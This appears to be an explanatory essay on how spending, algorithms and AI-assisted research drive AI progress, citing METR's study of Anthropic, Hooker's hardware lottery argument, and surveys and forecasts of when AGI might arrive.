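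GPT-4.5 and o3 show that the gain from a bigger budget depends on how a company spends it. This complicates a popular rule from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. He has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Taken literally, this means that tripling the budget buys slightly less than half the gain of a tenfold increase. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, disputes Altman's rule on the grounds that intelligence may not be a single quantity at all. GPT-6 Astra gives that objection some support, because it learned hidden games faster than most people but drove a car at one mile per hour.

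Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have done more than anything else to improve what models can do in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were among the world's best when they appeared. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power the company uses for training. Money still matters because finding better algorithms takes experiments, and Kaplan regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for research.

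### When AI does the research

In Bloom's equation, progress is expensive because people do the research, and a company can hire only so many of them. If AI systems could do the research instead, research effort could grow much faster.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic based on internal data and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version.

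METR's study offers more evidence about speed than about new ideas. According to McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. If so, people still choose the direction of the work, and AI helps them do it faster.

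In October 2026 Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At the end of November The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The October finding deserves more weight than an interview remark because it rests on an index that the laboratory tracks over time, but the situation may have changed since then.

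Much faster programming can speed up overall AI progress only a little. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on engineering. AI cuts the engineering to 25 days but doesn't shorten the other 60, which go to things like waiting for experiments to finish. The project then takes 85 days, about 1.18 times as fast.

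According to Davidson, whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If this ratio is above 1, progress will speed up when AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, because each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires. If it is below 1, progress will slow down, because ideas become harder to find faster than AI can add researchers. Davidson does not claim to know which is the case, and asks companies to publish the data needed to find out.

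### Does money narrow the search?

More money could also make research less varied. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation, the method used to train them, was well known by the late 1980s, but the networks ran slowly on ordinary processors. They became widely used only after researchers began running them on graphics cards, which companies had developed for video games but which also suit the arithmetic in neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did something similar with a handful of graphics cards.

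Companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that suit today's networks. Ideas that need the same arithmetic, such as LeCun's JEPA, can use these chips. A program that searches through symbolic rules, as AlexNot does, gains much less from the chips. Hooker's argument therefore applies most strongly to the kind of system that cveres thought necessary.

AI researchers are as scarce as chips. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed and colleagues. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao argues that OpenAI's bet on scale led the rest of the industry to follow and left other research directions short of people and money. Marcus has made the same complaint for years, though he also has an alternative to promote. Governments could fund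 what companies neglect, but Stanford HAI reports that the US government awarded only about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. American companies attracted 14 times as much private investment in 2025 alone.

Narrow funding predates language models. According to Transformer, by 1971 enthusiasm for hand-written rules had crowded out work on the perceptron, an early neural network. The field thereby neglected neural networks, the approach that eventually worked.

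Unusual ideas can receive a smaller share of a much larger budget and still get more money. If total spending triples while their share halves, they get 50% more than before. The large laboratories also run far more experiments than anyone could in 2012. But the boom makes research more expensive for everybody. IBTimes Australia reports that Meta attributed part of its higher spending forecast to rising component prices. Small research groups have to pay those prices too.

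The history of successful ideas supports both sides. Backpropagation became popular through academic work, and in 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto started the deep learning boom with a network trained on two graphics cards. The transformer came from Google in 2017, and OpenAI turned the chain of thought into a product. Money seems to have helped more with developing ideas than with having them, although the transformer is an important exception. Noah's prediction requires only that somebody has the idea and the funders notice it.

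### How soon?

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Critics of language models often quote this figure, but it supports only part of cveres's case, because a respondent who expected laboratories to find a new approach within five years would have given the same answer. The survey also came before the proofs of 2026 and the high scores on ARC-AGI-3, and some respondents have presumably changed their minds since.

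In a larger survey in 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines, without help, would outperform people at every task. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, whereas a year earlier the corresponding date had been 2060. For machines taking over every occupation, the date was 2116. The 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that most respondents had no settled view, so these surveys are a poor guide to timing.

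Individual forecasts are more definite but just as far apart:

- **Mowshowitz** wrote in November 2026 that a simple extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away, though he allows that bottlenecks may appear.
- **Amodei** gives 90% odds of his "country of geniuses" within ten years.
- **Sutskever** said in November 2025 that systems able to learn as people do were 5 to 20 years away.
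- **Marcus** bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, in December 2024 that AI would not manage eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

One task in Marcus's bet is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Claude's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that AI can now do this, but AI has not yet written the prize-winning book that the bet also requires.

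Forecasters who study the subject closely have recently been too cautious. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the length of tasks models can complete, argued that new training methods had improved models without faster growth in computing power. Its author still expected progress to slow in 2026 and 2027. METR's study found the opposite at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected this.

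The time between an idea and its success may be a better guide than any of these dates. Backpropagation became popular in 1986, but the data and graphics cards that made it dominant weren't available until 2012. The transformer led to GPT-3 in three years. Researchers described the chain of thought in January 2022, and OpenAI released a model trained to use it less than three years later. These are all successes, so they don't show how often ideas fail. They suggest an idea now spreads within about three years if it runs on chips that companies already own. To spread before October 2032, when cveres expected AI to look silly again, such an idea would have to appear by about 2029, and one that needed new hardware would probably have to exist already.
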